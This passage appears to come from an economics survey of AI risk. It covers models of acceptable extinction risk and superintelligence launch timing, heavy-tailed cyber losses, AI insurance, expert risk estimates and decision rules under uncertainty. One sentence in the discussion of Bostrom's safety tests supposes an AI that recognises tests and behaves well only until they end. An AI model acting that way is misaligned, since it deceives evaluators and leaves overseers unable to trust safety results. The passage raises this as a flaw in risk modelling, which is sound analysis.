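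The rising hazard also changes which kind of AI is best. At that highest acceptable hazard, AI that brings 30% growth leaves society no better off than no AI would. AI that brings 10% growth would raise total utility by about 4%, because the danger also grows more slowly. In Jones's models, by contrast, faster growth always strengthens the case for AI. A regulator who believes Growiec and Prettner's version should consider whether to slow AI-driven growth as well as whether to allow the technology.

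### When to launch superintelligence

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) measures outcomes in years of life instead of economic growth, and counts only people alive now. Bostrom expects that a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds human abilities, could cure ageing. People alive now have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that successful superintelligence would keep their yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them a life expectancy of 1,400 years.

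His simplest model is a choice between launching immediately and never launching. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. Jones's second model moves in the same direction when AI extends life by this much. With γ at 2 and 10% growth, lowering mortality to 1 in 1,400 a year would raise the cutoff to about 50%. It stays well below 97% mainly because Jones discounts the future and starts from a longer life expectancy.

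Bostrom then lets society wait while safety research reduces the risk. Suppose the current risk is p and research reduces it at a proportional rate r per year. Another year of waiting removes rp of risk, but about 1 in 40 people die in the meantime, and they lose whatever chance they had of a successful launch. Society should launch when the two balance:

rp + 1/1,400 = (1 − p)/40

The small term on the left is the year people live while waiting, as a share of the 1,400 years they hope for. The starting risk, which doesn't appear in the equation, affects how long society waits but not how low the risk must get before a launch. The table applies Bostrom's formula to several cases.

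| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is below | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Wait if risk starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 31 years |
| 5% | 32% | None | 9 years | 21 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 15 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |

Most of the waits are under ten years. Long waits make sense only if the risk starts very high and falls slowly. When the risk is more moderate, slow progress in reducing it is a reason to launch at once, because waiting achieves little.

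Bostrom adds discounting, a better quality of life after success, and diminishing value for extra years. He describes their effects as predictable and says they don't overturn the basic result, but they can matter a lot in particular cases. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year, the basic model favours launching immediately. Discounting future years at 3% changes the answer to a 29-year wait. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life today, the answer goes back to launching immediately. Someone could therefore get either answer by choosing assumptions that don't sound extreme.

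Bostrom uses his fuller models to advise moving quickly towards the capability, then pausing briefly before deploying it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system is built, when researchers can study it and use it in their work. Suppose research cuts the risk by 5% a year before the system exists and by 50% in the first year afterwards. Five years of early work would remove 23% of the risk, less than half of what that single later year would remove. With numbers like these, it makes sense to wait after the system is built rather than before. In his models, the best pause usually lasts from a few months to a few years.

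The case for hurrying to finish a system and then pausing depends on two assumptions in the models. The first is that safety research goes faster once the system is finished; otherwise there would be no safety reason to hurry. The second is that society can stop at that point. Bostrom says any lead the front-runner has is only a few months, which limits how long one developer could pause alone. He also lists ways a government pause could backfire, such as driving the work to less careful countries or becoming a permanent ban. A developer that hurried and then couldn't pause would lose time for safety research both before and after finishing the system.

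### Objections to counting life-years

Bostrom mentions in a footnote that his probability of doom could also stand for the expected fraction of people who die. So his simplest model gives the same score to a 97% chance that everyone dies and to a plan that is certain to kill 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find that plan monstrous, but the 97% chance of extinction is arguably worse, because the plan's survivors could have children and continue civilisation.

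One reply is that Bostrom doesn't offer the simplest model as his conclusion. It shows when a launch raises life expectancy, not when one is acceptable, and the later models add some of what it leaves out. Bostrom writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". This reply is fair for the 97% figure. But the later models still count only what living people gain or lose, so they treat the two kinds of disaster alike at whatever risk remains. In the table, a society that starts with a 50% risk and makes 5% progress a year launches with a 32% chance of killing everyone.

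In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects to Bostrom's focus on people alive today and on their well-being instead of their preferences. He thinks most ordinary people wouldn't accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in order to live to 1,000. He also argues that nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and he faults Bostrom for not mentioning consent. Bostrom is open about considering only existing people and leaves future generations for later work.

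How much this omission matters depends on how strongly people want humanity to continue. Suppose each living person values humanity's survival as much as F extra years of their own life, and that humanity would survive without superintelligence. The limit in the simplest model becomes 1,360/(1,400 + F). If F is 400 years, ten times what the average person has left, the limit falls from 97% to 76%. If F is 4,000 years, it falls to 25%. Even fairly strong concern for the future doesn't bring the limit close to the few per cent that Jones gets without longer lives. The limit stays high mostly because of the assumed 1,400 years of life, and Bostrom's only evidence for that number is the death rates of healthy 20-year-olds.

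### One planner, a given hazard and a coin toss

In all of these models, a single planner decides for everyone, which hides disagreements between people. In Jones's first model with γ at 2, someone who consumes half the American average should want to run the AI at any hazard below 4% a year, while someone who consumes twice the average should refuse above 0.8%. Bostrom points out a similar conflict between the old or sick, who may die before a safer launch, and the young, who can wait for one.

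A single planner also has no rivals. Suppose AI carries a one-time extinction risk of 10% and two countries both have a cutoff of 4.9%. A planner in charge of both would refuse AI. But if one country adopts it, the other faces the 10% risk anyway. If a second adoption adds little risk, the other country gains little safety by refusing and gives up the growth, so both will adopt AI even though each would prefer that neither did. The cutoff is then useful as the basis for an agreement between them, but not as advice to either one alone.

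The modellers also choose the hazard curve in advance. The hazard is constant in Jones's first model, falls with spending in his later one, rises with consumption in Growiec and Prettner's, and falls with time in Bostrom's. Nobody has measured any of these curves.

Finally, misalignment in these models is a fixed probability that nothing the AI does can change. Growiec and Prettner go furthest in describing how AI might fail. They separate the chances that transformative AI arrives, that it takes over, that its goals are wrong from the start, and that it can't correct them later. Setting all four at one half gives a 19% chance of doom, but the odds are still fixed. The same is true when Bostrom adds safety tests. A system with a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe has a 30% chance of failing each test. A system that could recognise a test and behave well until it was over would fail far less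 often, and a planner who relied on the results would launch too early.

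## Loss distributions with unknown or heavy tails

Choi's finance firm would make the same decision whether every breach cost the same amount or most cost little and a few were ruinous, as long as the average loss severity (λ) was the same. For any given deployment and defence spending, its profit falls in a straight line as λ rises, so its expected profit depends only on the average of λ.

Using the average loss makes sense for a risk-neutral firm that knows it. In practice, the firm has to estimate it from past breaches. These can be a poor guide if the loss distribution has a heavy tail, because rare, very large losses then dominate the average. In the extreme case, the average isn't finite.

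### How a heavy tail changes the average

Economists often describe heavy tails with a Pareto distribution. If the smallest possible loss is 1, the chance that a loss exceeds x is

P(loss > x) = x^(−a)

The tail exponent (a) determines how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. If a is 2, a loss ten times as large is a hundred times as rare, so each tenfold increase in size adds a tenth as much to the average as the one before. If a is 0.7, such a loss is only about five times as rare, so each tenfold increase adds about twice as much as the one before and the total grows without limit. The average is infinite whenever a is 1 or less.

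No real breach can cost more than the world owns, so suppose that no loss can exceed some limit K. The average is then

average loss = 1 + (K^(1−a) − 1)/(1 − a)

for any a other than 1. The table applies this to the finance firm. It assumes that λ follows the same distribution, scaled to average 1.25 when K is 10,000, and it keeps capability (θ) and readiness (μ) at 2.

| Largest possible loss (K) | Average loss, a = 0.7 | Best deployment, a = 0.7 | Average loss, a = 2 | Best deployment, a = 2 |
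|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 | 3.46 | 1.99 | 1.85 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 1.84 | 2.00 | 1.84 |
| 1,000,000 | 208 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.84 |

The limit hardly matters when the exponent is 2, but at 0.7 it determines whether the firm should deploy no AI or nearly as much as it would without breach risk (4.00).

Past breaches don't show what the limit K is. Suppose a is 0.7 and K is 1,000,000. About three-quarters of the average loss then comes from the amount by which losses exceed 10,000, but a sample of 602 breaches, the size of IBM's, has a 38% chance of containing no loss above 10,000. Small errors in the exponent a also change the average substantially, since it is 75 if a is 0.8 and 626 if a is 0.6.

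### What the data on cyber losses show

In *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, Maillart and Sornette (2008) studied 956 thefts and leaks of personal data between 2000 and 2008, mostly in the United States. Among incidents that exposed more than about 70,000 people's details, they estimated a tail exponent of 0.7, give or take 0.1. The exponent was about the same for businesses, universities, government agencies and medical institutions, and it stayed stable as the number of incidents grew enormously. With an exponent this low, total losses rise faster than the number of incidents, so twice as many incidents would typically expose about 2.7 times as many people.

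Later studies of cyber losses have produced similar figures. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, cite two that put the exponent between 0.6 and 0.7, about the same as for nuclear accidents. They acknowledge that real losses are finite because the world has a finite amount of money, but they warn that capping losses in the model can give varying or misleading results. The finance firm's three different answers are an example.

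Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, made the most recent estimate, using insurance claims filed between 2020 and 2024. They used a language model to group claims that shared a cause, such as the hack of the file-transfer program MOVEit. They found more than 150 events that hit at least two organisations and estimated an exponent of 0.74. One of their equations prints 1.74, but the result they give is correct for 0.74. They extrapolate that a $200 billion event would happen about once every 206 years, though the standard deviation of that estimate is 621 years.

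Henderson and colleagues find this encouraging, because two natural disasters in the past 20 years cost more than $200 billion and the insurance market survived. Their figures also support a gloomier reading, because the largest events, which nobody has seen, would contribute most to the average annual loss. Dividing the size of each event by its expected interval gives about $0.5 billion a year for a $2 billion event, $1 billion for a $200 billion event and $2.2 billion for a $2 trillion event.

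Some evidence also supports thinner tails. In Henderson and colleagues' data, two distributions with finite averages fitted slightly better than the Pareto distribution, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. One was the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. *Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age* (2021) describes earlier work that also fitted a lognormal to breach sizes. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) analysed 208,037 complaints to the French gendarmerie and found a heavy tail but a finite average. But most of those complaints came from individuals, and fraud made up 87.5% of the losses of €500 or more, so they are weak evidence about breaches at large firms. The researchers also had to check the 1,100 largest claims by hand, partly because a missing decimal point could turn €500 into €50,000.

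The two main studies also don't measure losses in money. Maillart and Sornette count people whose data leaked, and Henderson and colleagues count organisations that filed claims. If doubling the number of victims raised the total cost by only about 60%, both exponents would be slightly above 1 when measured in money, and the average loss would be finite. Henderson and colleagues cite research in which the cost per record falls as breaches get larger. An exponent near or below 1 seems likely for the sizes seen so far, but the data don't show where the pattern stops.

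### Losses larger than the firm

Limited liability means a company's owners can lose only what they have invested, so a breach can't cost them more than the firm's net worth. Suppose that a is 0.7, the largest possible loss is 1,000,000 and the firm's net worth is 100. The average breach costs society 208, but the firm pays only 11 of that. The other 197 falls on customers, business partners and anyone else the breach harms.

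Outsiders therefore lose 18 times as much as the firm, whereas Choi assumes 1 to 1.5 times in the illustrations. Only 4% of breaches cause losses greater than the firm's net worth, so the firm could operate for years without anyone noticing the problem. If a were 2, the firm would pay more than 99% of the average loss and limited liability would hardly matter.

The firm's incentive to contain breaches also changes. In Choi's model, containment scales down every loss, so the firm itself gains from it. Suppose instead that containment limits the worst case, for example by dividing customer records among systems that an intruder can't move between. If this cuts the largest possible loss from 1,000,000 to 1,000, the average loss to society falls from 208 to 24. The firm still pays 11 on average, because it would go bankrupt at 100 either way, so it has no financial reason to spend on this kind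 of containment.

Maillart and Sornette found that the largest losses grow faster than the organisation, so one with twice as many employees has a worst-case loss about 2.5 times as large. If the same pattern held for separate parts of one organisation, splitting its records in half would cut the worst-case loss by about 60%.

### The dismal theorem

Bankruptcy does not cap society's losses, so a heavy tail could in principle dominate all its decisions. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that this can happen even when nobody assumes a heavy tail at the start, a result known as the dismal theorem.

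Suppose that the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve of unknown width. Anyone who estimates the width from limited data has to allow for it being larger than it looks. Averaging over the possible widths gives a distribution with a heavier tail, in which the chance of a very large fall in log consumption shrinks only as a power of the fall's size. But with the utility function that Jones uses, one more unit of consumption is worth c^(−γ), which grows exponentially as log consumption falls. Exponential growth always overtakes a power, so the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption is infinite. More data makes the tail thinner but, as *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) sets out, it remains a power law.

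Taken literally, the theorem implies that society should give up almost everything it has today for slightly more security tomorrow. Weitzman didn't recommend that, and he made the result finite with a parameter similar to the value of a life, but for civilisation as a whole. The best policy then depends heavily on that parameter, much as the finance firm's deployment depended on K.

William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economics of climate change, replied that the theorem needs two strong conditions. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010), he showed that utility must fall without limit as consumption approaches zero, and that near-zero consumption must be likely enough. In his simplified version, the probability density near zero consumption is proportional to c^k, and expected utility is finite as long as

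k + 2 > γ

A heavy tail alone doesn't make expected utility infinite. Expected utility is finite if γ is 2.5 and k is 1.5, but not if γ is 3.5 and k is 1.

Nordhaus also considered an asteroid that society could deflect for $10 trillion. Under Weitzman's utility function, society should pay even if the chance of an impact were 1 in 10^20. Nordhaus thought this conclusion unrealistic and proposed treating near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad. He added that the theorem doesn't include policies. If no policy could prevent the worst outcomes, they wouldn't affect the choice between the available policies.

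Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, made a similar objection in a 2011 symposium. He argued that once the value of extra consumption has an upper limit, a thin-tailed distribution can justify more spending on prevention than a heavy-tailed one. In the same symposium, Weitzman (2011) said he was far more committed to his basic ideas than to the particular form he had given them. The replies defeat the claim that expected utility must break down, but they leave intact Weitzman's practical point that an analyst who ignores the tail should explain why it is safe to do so.

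The theorem doesn't apply to Jones's models of AI because they set the utility of death at zero, which makes extinction a finite loss. However, his utility function falls without limit as survivors' consumption approaches zero. With γ at 2, it turns negative when consumption drops below a seventh of today's level, or about $5,700 a year. Extending the models to AI disasters that impoverish people without killing them would require adding a floor.

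In Jones's models, the uncertainty that matters is instead about the probability of extinction. The decision to take a one-time gamble depends only on the average probability. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that the risk from AI is 1% and a 10% chance that it is 50%. The average is 5.9%, so a society with a risk cutoff of 4.9% should refuse, even though the risk is probably well below the cutoff. If the pessimistic figure were 30%, the average would be 3.9% and the society should adopt AI.

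Uncertainty about the yearly extinction hazard can make it optimal to use AI for longer. Suppose the hazard is equally likely to be zero or 2% a year, which averages 1%. With γ at 2, the optimal period of use rises slightly, from 4.5 years to 5. With logarithmic utility, it rises from 40 years to forever. Society then accepts a 50% chance of extinction because the benefits of running a harmless AI grow without limit.

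### What insurers can price

Insurers stake their own money on their loss estimates, and their response to AI has been mixed. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla began selling cover through Lloyd's of London for losses from AI tools that malfunction. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurance policies, wrote optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. Insurers would want such exclusions if they feared a heavy tail, but they also avoid risks that have no claims history.

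*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to price AI agents without that history. The method, trace-economic underwriting, sets a price for each job from a log of the agent's actions and what the customer had at stake. The stakes matter because deleting a file might be harmless in a test environment but disastrous at a bank. Fixed rules turn the log and the stakes into an expected claim, so customers and insurers can inspect the reasoning.

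In a simulated portfolio, the average pricing error was $17,700 per job when all customers paid the same price and $569 with the new method. But the researchers wrote the rules that generated the losses, so the test can't show whether real losses follow those rules. Experts checked 300 of the method's loss labels and accepted 295. Xu and colleagues point out that this supports the labelling but not the size of the losses.

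The method also doesn't solve the problem of heavy tails. The theorem behind it assumes that losses have a maximum, and the number of comparable jobs an insurer needs rises with the fourth power of that maximum. If the maximum were ten times as large and everything else stayed the same, the insurer would need 10,000 times as many jobs. In the simulations, accurate prices alone didn't keep the insurer solvent. A large extra charge for extreme losses raised the solvency rate from 4.5% to 79.8%, but fewer customers bought cover.

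Selling more policies doesn't protect an insurer against a faulty update that hits every customer at once. Suppose such an event has a 1% chance of happening in a given year and would cost 100 per customer, compared with 1 in an ordinary year. The average annual cost per customer is about 2, but the standard deviation is almost 10 however many customers the insurer has. Even independent losses are hard to pool if their tail exponent is 0.7 and they have no cap. The typical loss per policy would be about seven times as high in a pool of 100 as for a single policy. Insurers can avoid this by capping what each policy pays, but then someone else bears the losses above the cap.

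### Estimating losses that have never happened

Insurers can't use claims data alone to price disasters that have no precedent. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Dark Speculation* writing detailed scenarios of such disasters and asking underwriters to price them. The US Treasury already does something similar for terrorism. It has asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta.

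In one proposal, a group writes a specific story about an AI catastrophe, such as a terrorist using a chemistry model to make a nerve agent and releasing it on the New York subway. A separate group of underwriters estimates how likely the event is and what it would cost. An agency adds the result to its total estimate and commissions another story. Analysts who rely only on the historical record would leave out most of these events. For example, a disaster with a 1 in 1,000 chance per year and a cost of $50 billion adds $50 million to the expected yearly loss, even if it never happens in anyone's lifetime.

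Carpenter and colleagues warn that this process can also inflate the risk. A frightening story might lead the underwriters to overestimate its probability, and one bad estimate could push the total past the point at which a regulator bans or delays the technology. If the underwriters put the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster at 1% when it is really 0.01%, they would add $10 billion a year to the total instead of $100 million. The danger is greatest early on, when there are few other estimates to dilute the error, and someone who never speculated might avoid the error altogether.

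Their remedy is to keep the storytellers and the underwriters independent, so that the underwriters can be sceptical. This seems sensible, but their model assumes that underwriters are good at spotting exaggeration, which is difficult to check when the disasters haven't happened. It also assumes that the average loss is finite, so the method can add missing scenarios to a loss distribution but can't measure how heavy its tail is.

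### What a regulator should do differently

Changing the tail exponent can reverse the ranking of policies. The next table uses the earlier firm, with a net worth of 100 and a largest possible loss of 1,000,000. It shows the expected loss for each breach that would have happened without the policy, excluding the cost of the policies. Under compulsory cover, the firm must buy fairly priced insurance that pays for losses up to 1,000.

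| Policy | Firm pays, a = 0.7 | Outsiders pay, a = 0.7 | Total, a = 0.7 | Total, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 197 | 208 | 2.0 |
| Half as many breaches | 5 | 99 | 104 | 1.0 |
| Compulsory cover up to 1,000 | 24 | 184 | 208 | 2.0 |
| Containment that limits losses to 1,000 | 11 | 13 | 24 | 2.0 |
| Containment and compulsory cover | 24 | 0 | 24 | 2.0 |

With an exponent of 2, preventing half of all breaches is the best policy and containing the worst ones achieves almost nothing, but with an exponent of 0.7, containment is far better. The two are about equally good when the exponent is close to 1, which is also the point where the average loss would become infinite if losses had no upper limit. To choose between them, a regulator only needs to know whether the exponent is above or below 1. The data on cyber losses somewhat favor containment.

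Compulsory insurance works best alongside containment. On its own, it leaves outsiders with most of the loss, because the worst breaches exceed what the policy pays. Once containment limits losses to 1,000, the same policy compensates everyone. Insurance can also give the firm a reason to limit its losses further, but only if the insurer lowers the firm's premium for doing so instead of charging every customer the same price.

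Capital requirements, which make a firm hold enough money to pay for its losses, have a similar weakness. European rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive 99.5% of years. If a regulator required the firm in the table to hold enough for 99.5% of breaches, the firm would need about 1,900 if a were 0.7, and this would cover only 14% of its expected loss. The same standard would cover 96% if a were 2. A regulator could instead require enough capital to survive a particular disaster. *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (2026) takes this approach, using scenarios in which an outage hits almost all of an insurer's customers, without assigning them probabilities. But it assumes that each customer's loss is moderate, which is more plausible if the customers have contained their systems.

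*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, which all combine hard guarantees against unacceptable events with estimates of how likely other failures are. The paper notes that such guarantees are difficult for AI because nobody fully understands how the systems work inside. A limit on which records an agent can reach is easier to guarantee, because ordinary software can enforce it whatever the agent tries to do.

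## Unknown probabilities and the choice of decision rule

An insurer can study past claims before guessing how heavy the tail of losses is. For the chance that AI kills everyone, there are only opinions, and informed people give figures from below 0.01% to above 50%. A planner needs a rule for turning that range into one choice before using it in the models.

### How far informed estimates differ

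In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to see whether people who disagreed could persuade each other. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, the 169 participants included 80 superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) and 89 experts. The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the median estimates were 2.13% and 12% respectively.

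In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that four months of discussion hardly changed either side's views. They suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, because a bad forecast for 2100 would not embarrass anyone soon. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes another such discussion, among 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group at 0.12%.

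Track records don't settle who is right. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between accuracy on those questions and beliefs about long-term risk. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. This weakens the lowest risk estimates somewhat, because they rest partly on expectations of slow progress. When asked to assume that AI could fully replace human labour by 2070, superforecasters raised their median estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%.

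Later surveys used different questions and different people. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains the methods of a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers to a similar question from an audience at Harvard. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) presents an expert panel's separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress.

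| Group | Outcome caused by AI | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | 5% |
| Harvard audience, before the event | Extinction or severe disempowerment | About 50% |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | Death of over 10% of humanity by 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | Death of over 10% of humanity by 2100 | 10% |

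The Harvard audience chose to attend an event about AI risk, so its figure is weak evidence of what anyone else thinks. The researchers' figure is harder to dismiss. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought the questions presupposed an existential threat. But AI Impacts found the same 5% median among researchers who had barely thought about the subject, so committed worriers are unlikely to have produced the result. The figure could still be inaccurate, and AI Impacts itself calls such forecasts rough estimates.

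The researchers' mean was 16.2%, three times their median. A planner with a risk cutoff of 10% would therefore adopt AI if they used the median but not if they used the mean. Estimates also depend on what counts as a catastrophe. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, but $100 billion of damage was enough to count as catastrophic.

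Individuals' estimates differ even more than those of groups. Growiec and Prettner attribute an estimate below 0.01% to the AI researcher Yann LeCun and estimates of about 10–25% to the heads of several leading AI companies. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites an estimate of about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. He also cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the probability at 70% within three years if governments neither regulate AI nor coordinate a slowdown.

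Some of this disagreement may come from experts not having read enough about AI safety. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that many AI experts had limited exposure to the field's central ideas. But the tournament's participants spent months on the arguments and still disagreed, so a government can't count on experts agreeing before it has to decide.

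### Rules for choosing without agreed odds

Under Bayesian averaging, the planner gives each possible case a probability and picks the action with the highest average payoff. If nobody can defend any particular probabilities, a common fallback is to treat all cases as equally likely.

In the version of maximin that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out in 1989, the planner considers a set of probability distributions, calculates an action's expected utility under each, and scores the action by the lowest result. A milder version scores it by a weighted average of the lowest and highest results.

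Smooth ambiguity aversion lies between averaging and maximin. The planner still puts odds on the cases, but a function φ gives less credit for good cases than it takes away for bad ones:

score = average of φ(payoff in each case)

This works like risk aversion, except that the planner dislikes a payoff that depends on which case is true. A convenient choice is φ(x) = −e^(−ax), where a larger a means a stronger dislike.

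Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought robust control into economics from engineering. Their planner has one best-guess model but fears that it is wrong, and so imagines an opponent who can swap it for a worse one. The opponent pays a price for moving away from the best guess:

score = lowest value of [expected utility under the swapped model + k × its distance from the best guess]

The distance is relative entropy, which measures how easily one could distinguish the two models using data. If k is large, the planner trusts the best guess and behaves much like a Bayesian. If k is close to zero, the planner prepares for the worst model available.

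Under minimax regret, a rule that goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage, the planner picks the action whose largest regret is smallest. An action's regret in a given case is the best payoff available in that case minus the action's own payoff. The economist Charles Manski has long argued for using this rule in public policy. *Credible Social Planning under Uncertainty* criticizes researchers for usually assuming that the planner knows enough to find the optimal action.

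These rules require different inputs. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (2026) favours the weighted mix of best and worst cases because it needs only the set of possible distributions and the weight, whereas smooth ambiguity aversion also needs probabilities over that set. Robust control needs a best guess and a value for k, and nobody has measured either for AI.

### One planner, two possible hazards

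Jones's log-utility planner (γ = 1) shows how much the rule matters. With 10% growth, running AI for T years has a payoff of

e^(−δT) × (6 + 0.1T)

Suppose the hazard δ is either 1% or 2% a year. Jones treats these values separately, and the best choice is 40 years of use at 1% and none at 2%. In the next two tables, both values are possible in a single decision. A payoff increase of 0.1 in these tables is worth about as much as 10% more consumption for everyone.

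| Years of use | Payoff if δ = 1% | Payoff if δ = 2% | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 0.70 |
| 7.5 | 6.26 | 5.81 | 6.04 | 0.44 |
| 11.7 | 6.38 | 5.67 | 6.03 | 0.33 |
| 40 | 6.70 | 4.49 | 5.60 | 1.51 |

At even odds, the average peaks at 7.5 years of use. A maximin planner considers only the 2% column, where every year of use makes things worse, and so never turns the AI on. Minimax regret gives 11.7 years, where the two possible mistakes are equally bad. By comparison, refusing AI could forgo 0.70, and running it for 40 years could lose 1.51.

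Deep uncertainty alone is therefore not an argument for caution. Two equally ignorant planners can differ by more than a decade in how long they run the AI, and the one who uses minimax regret runs it longer than the one who simply averages.

Each choice is also what an averaging planner would do with some particular odds, which makes the rules easier to compare:

| Rule | Years of use | Chance of a 2% hazard that would justify it |
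|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret | 11.7 | 42% |
| Averaging at even odds | 7.5 | 50% |
| Smooth ambiguity aversion, a = 2 | 3.1 | 59% |
| Smooth ambiguity aversion, a = 10 | 1.0 | 64% |
| Maximin | 0 | 67% or more |

Robust control and smooth ambiguity aversion give the same answers here if the best guess is even odds and k is 1/a. Someone who finds maximin too extreme can ask whether they would bet at two to one that the hazard is 2%. Anyone who prefers minimax regret has to accept that it treats the safer case as more likely, although no evidence supports this.

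The shape of the utility function still matters more than the choice of decision rule. With γ at 2, averaging gives 0.9 years, maximin gives 0 and minimax regret gives 1.4.

### When the rule changes a yes-or-no decision

For a one-time gamble, the survey estimates can be used directly. Jones's society with γ at 2 and 10% growth has a risk cutoff of 4.9% if AI doesn't extend life. The tournament's two medians for extinction, 0.38% and 3%, are both below the cutoff, so the society adopts AI under every rule. The later collaboration's estimates are 0.12% and 20%, treating existential catastrophe as extinction. With these, the society refuses AI under averaging at even odds, maximin and minimax regret. The average is about 10%, the worst case of 20% is also above the cutoff, and adopting AI at a 20% risk would cause three times as much regret as refusing it at 0.12%.

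When the low estimate is close to zero, these rules disagree only if the high estimate falls between 4.9% and just under 10%. In that range, a society using maximin refuses AI, while societies using the other rules adopt it. Outside that range the rules agree, so a government would do better to debate whose estimates to admit than which rule to use.

### Why averaging can be the least cautious rule

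Averaging can also lead to a choice that looks reckless. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the hazard is 1% a year and a 10% chance that it is 20%. The average hazard is 2.9%, and a log-utility planner who knew the hazard was exactly 2.9% would never use the AI. But a planner who averages payoffs across the two possibilities prefers 40 years of use to none, with an average payoff of 6.03 compared with 6.00, and accepts a total extinction risk of 40%.

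The reason is that people can die only once, which limits the loss. If the hazard is 20%, society probably doesn't survive the first decade, so further use adds almost nothing to the loss. In the dangerous case, society can lose at most the whole payoff of 6, which at a 10% chance is an expected loss of 0.60. In the safer case, the gain is 0.70, which at a 90% chance is a slightly larger expected gain of 0.63.

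Short trials do badly under this calculation. The average payoff falls to 5.79 after about eight years and doesn't get back above 6 until about year 30, because most of the danger comes early and most of the growth comes late. A planner who must fix the period in advance should therefore choose the longest period available or not start.

With γ at 2, the planner does not use AI at all. Utility is already close to its ceiling, so the safer case offers a gain of only 0.08, and no period of use makes up for the dangerous case. Under maximin, the planner also chooses zero use, with either utility function. Under minimax regret, the log-utility planner uses AI for about eight months. These results make the 40-year answer hard to take seriously as advice. It depends on logarithmic utility, under which a 55-fold rise in consumption is worth a great deal, and on a margin of 0.03 that a slightly higher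 chance of the dangerous case would erase.

### A firm that doesn't know its loss severity

A firm faces the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose capability (θ) and readiness (μ) are both 2 in Choi's model, and loss severity (λ) is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2.

| How the firm decides | Deployment | Defence spending | Profit if λ = 0.5 | Profit if λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average λ | 1.84 | 1.07 | 3.43 | −0.05 |
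| Maximin | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| Minimax regret | 2.00 | 1.00 | 3.67 | −0.33 |
| Learns λ before choosing defence | 2.00 | 0 or 2.00 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

The maximin firm accepts an expected profit of 1.25 instead of 1.69, about a quarter less, so that it can't lose money. A clinic near bankruptcy might find that worthwhile, but a large bank probably shouldn't.

If the firm expects to learn λ in time to adjust its defences, it deploys more and its expected profit rises to 2.00. It would therefore pay up to 0.31 for an audit that revealed what an intruder could reach, and up to 0.81 if the audit also came before it chose deployment. Defence spending is almost the same under all three rules, so the firm can set its security budget without first choosing a rule.

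### Objections to the cautious rules

The result of maximin depends entirely on which cases the planner admits. The log-utility planner refuses AI if any hazard on the list exceeds 1.67% a year. A 50% chance of extinction by 2100, spread evenly, is a hazard of about 0.9% a year, and if that were the worst case on the list, maximin would give 47 years of use. Williams's 70% within three years is a hazard of about 40% a year. Adding that estimate would reduce the 47 years to zero, however low the other estimates were.

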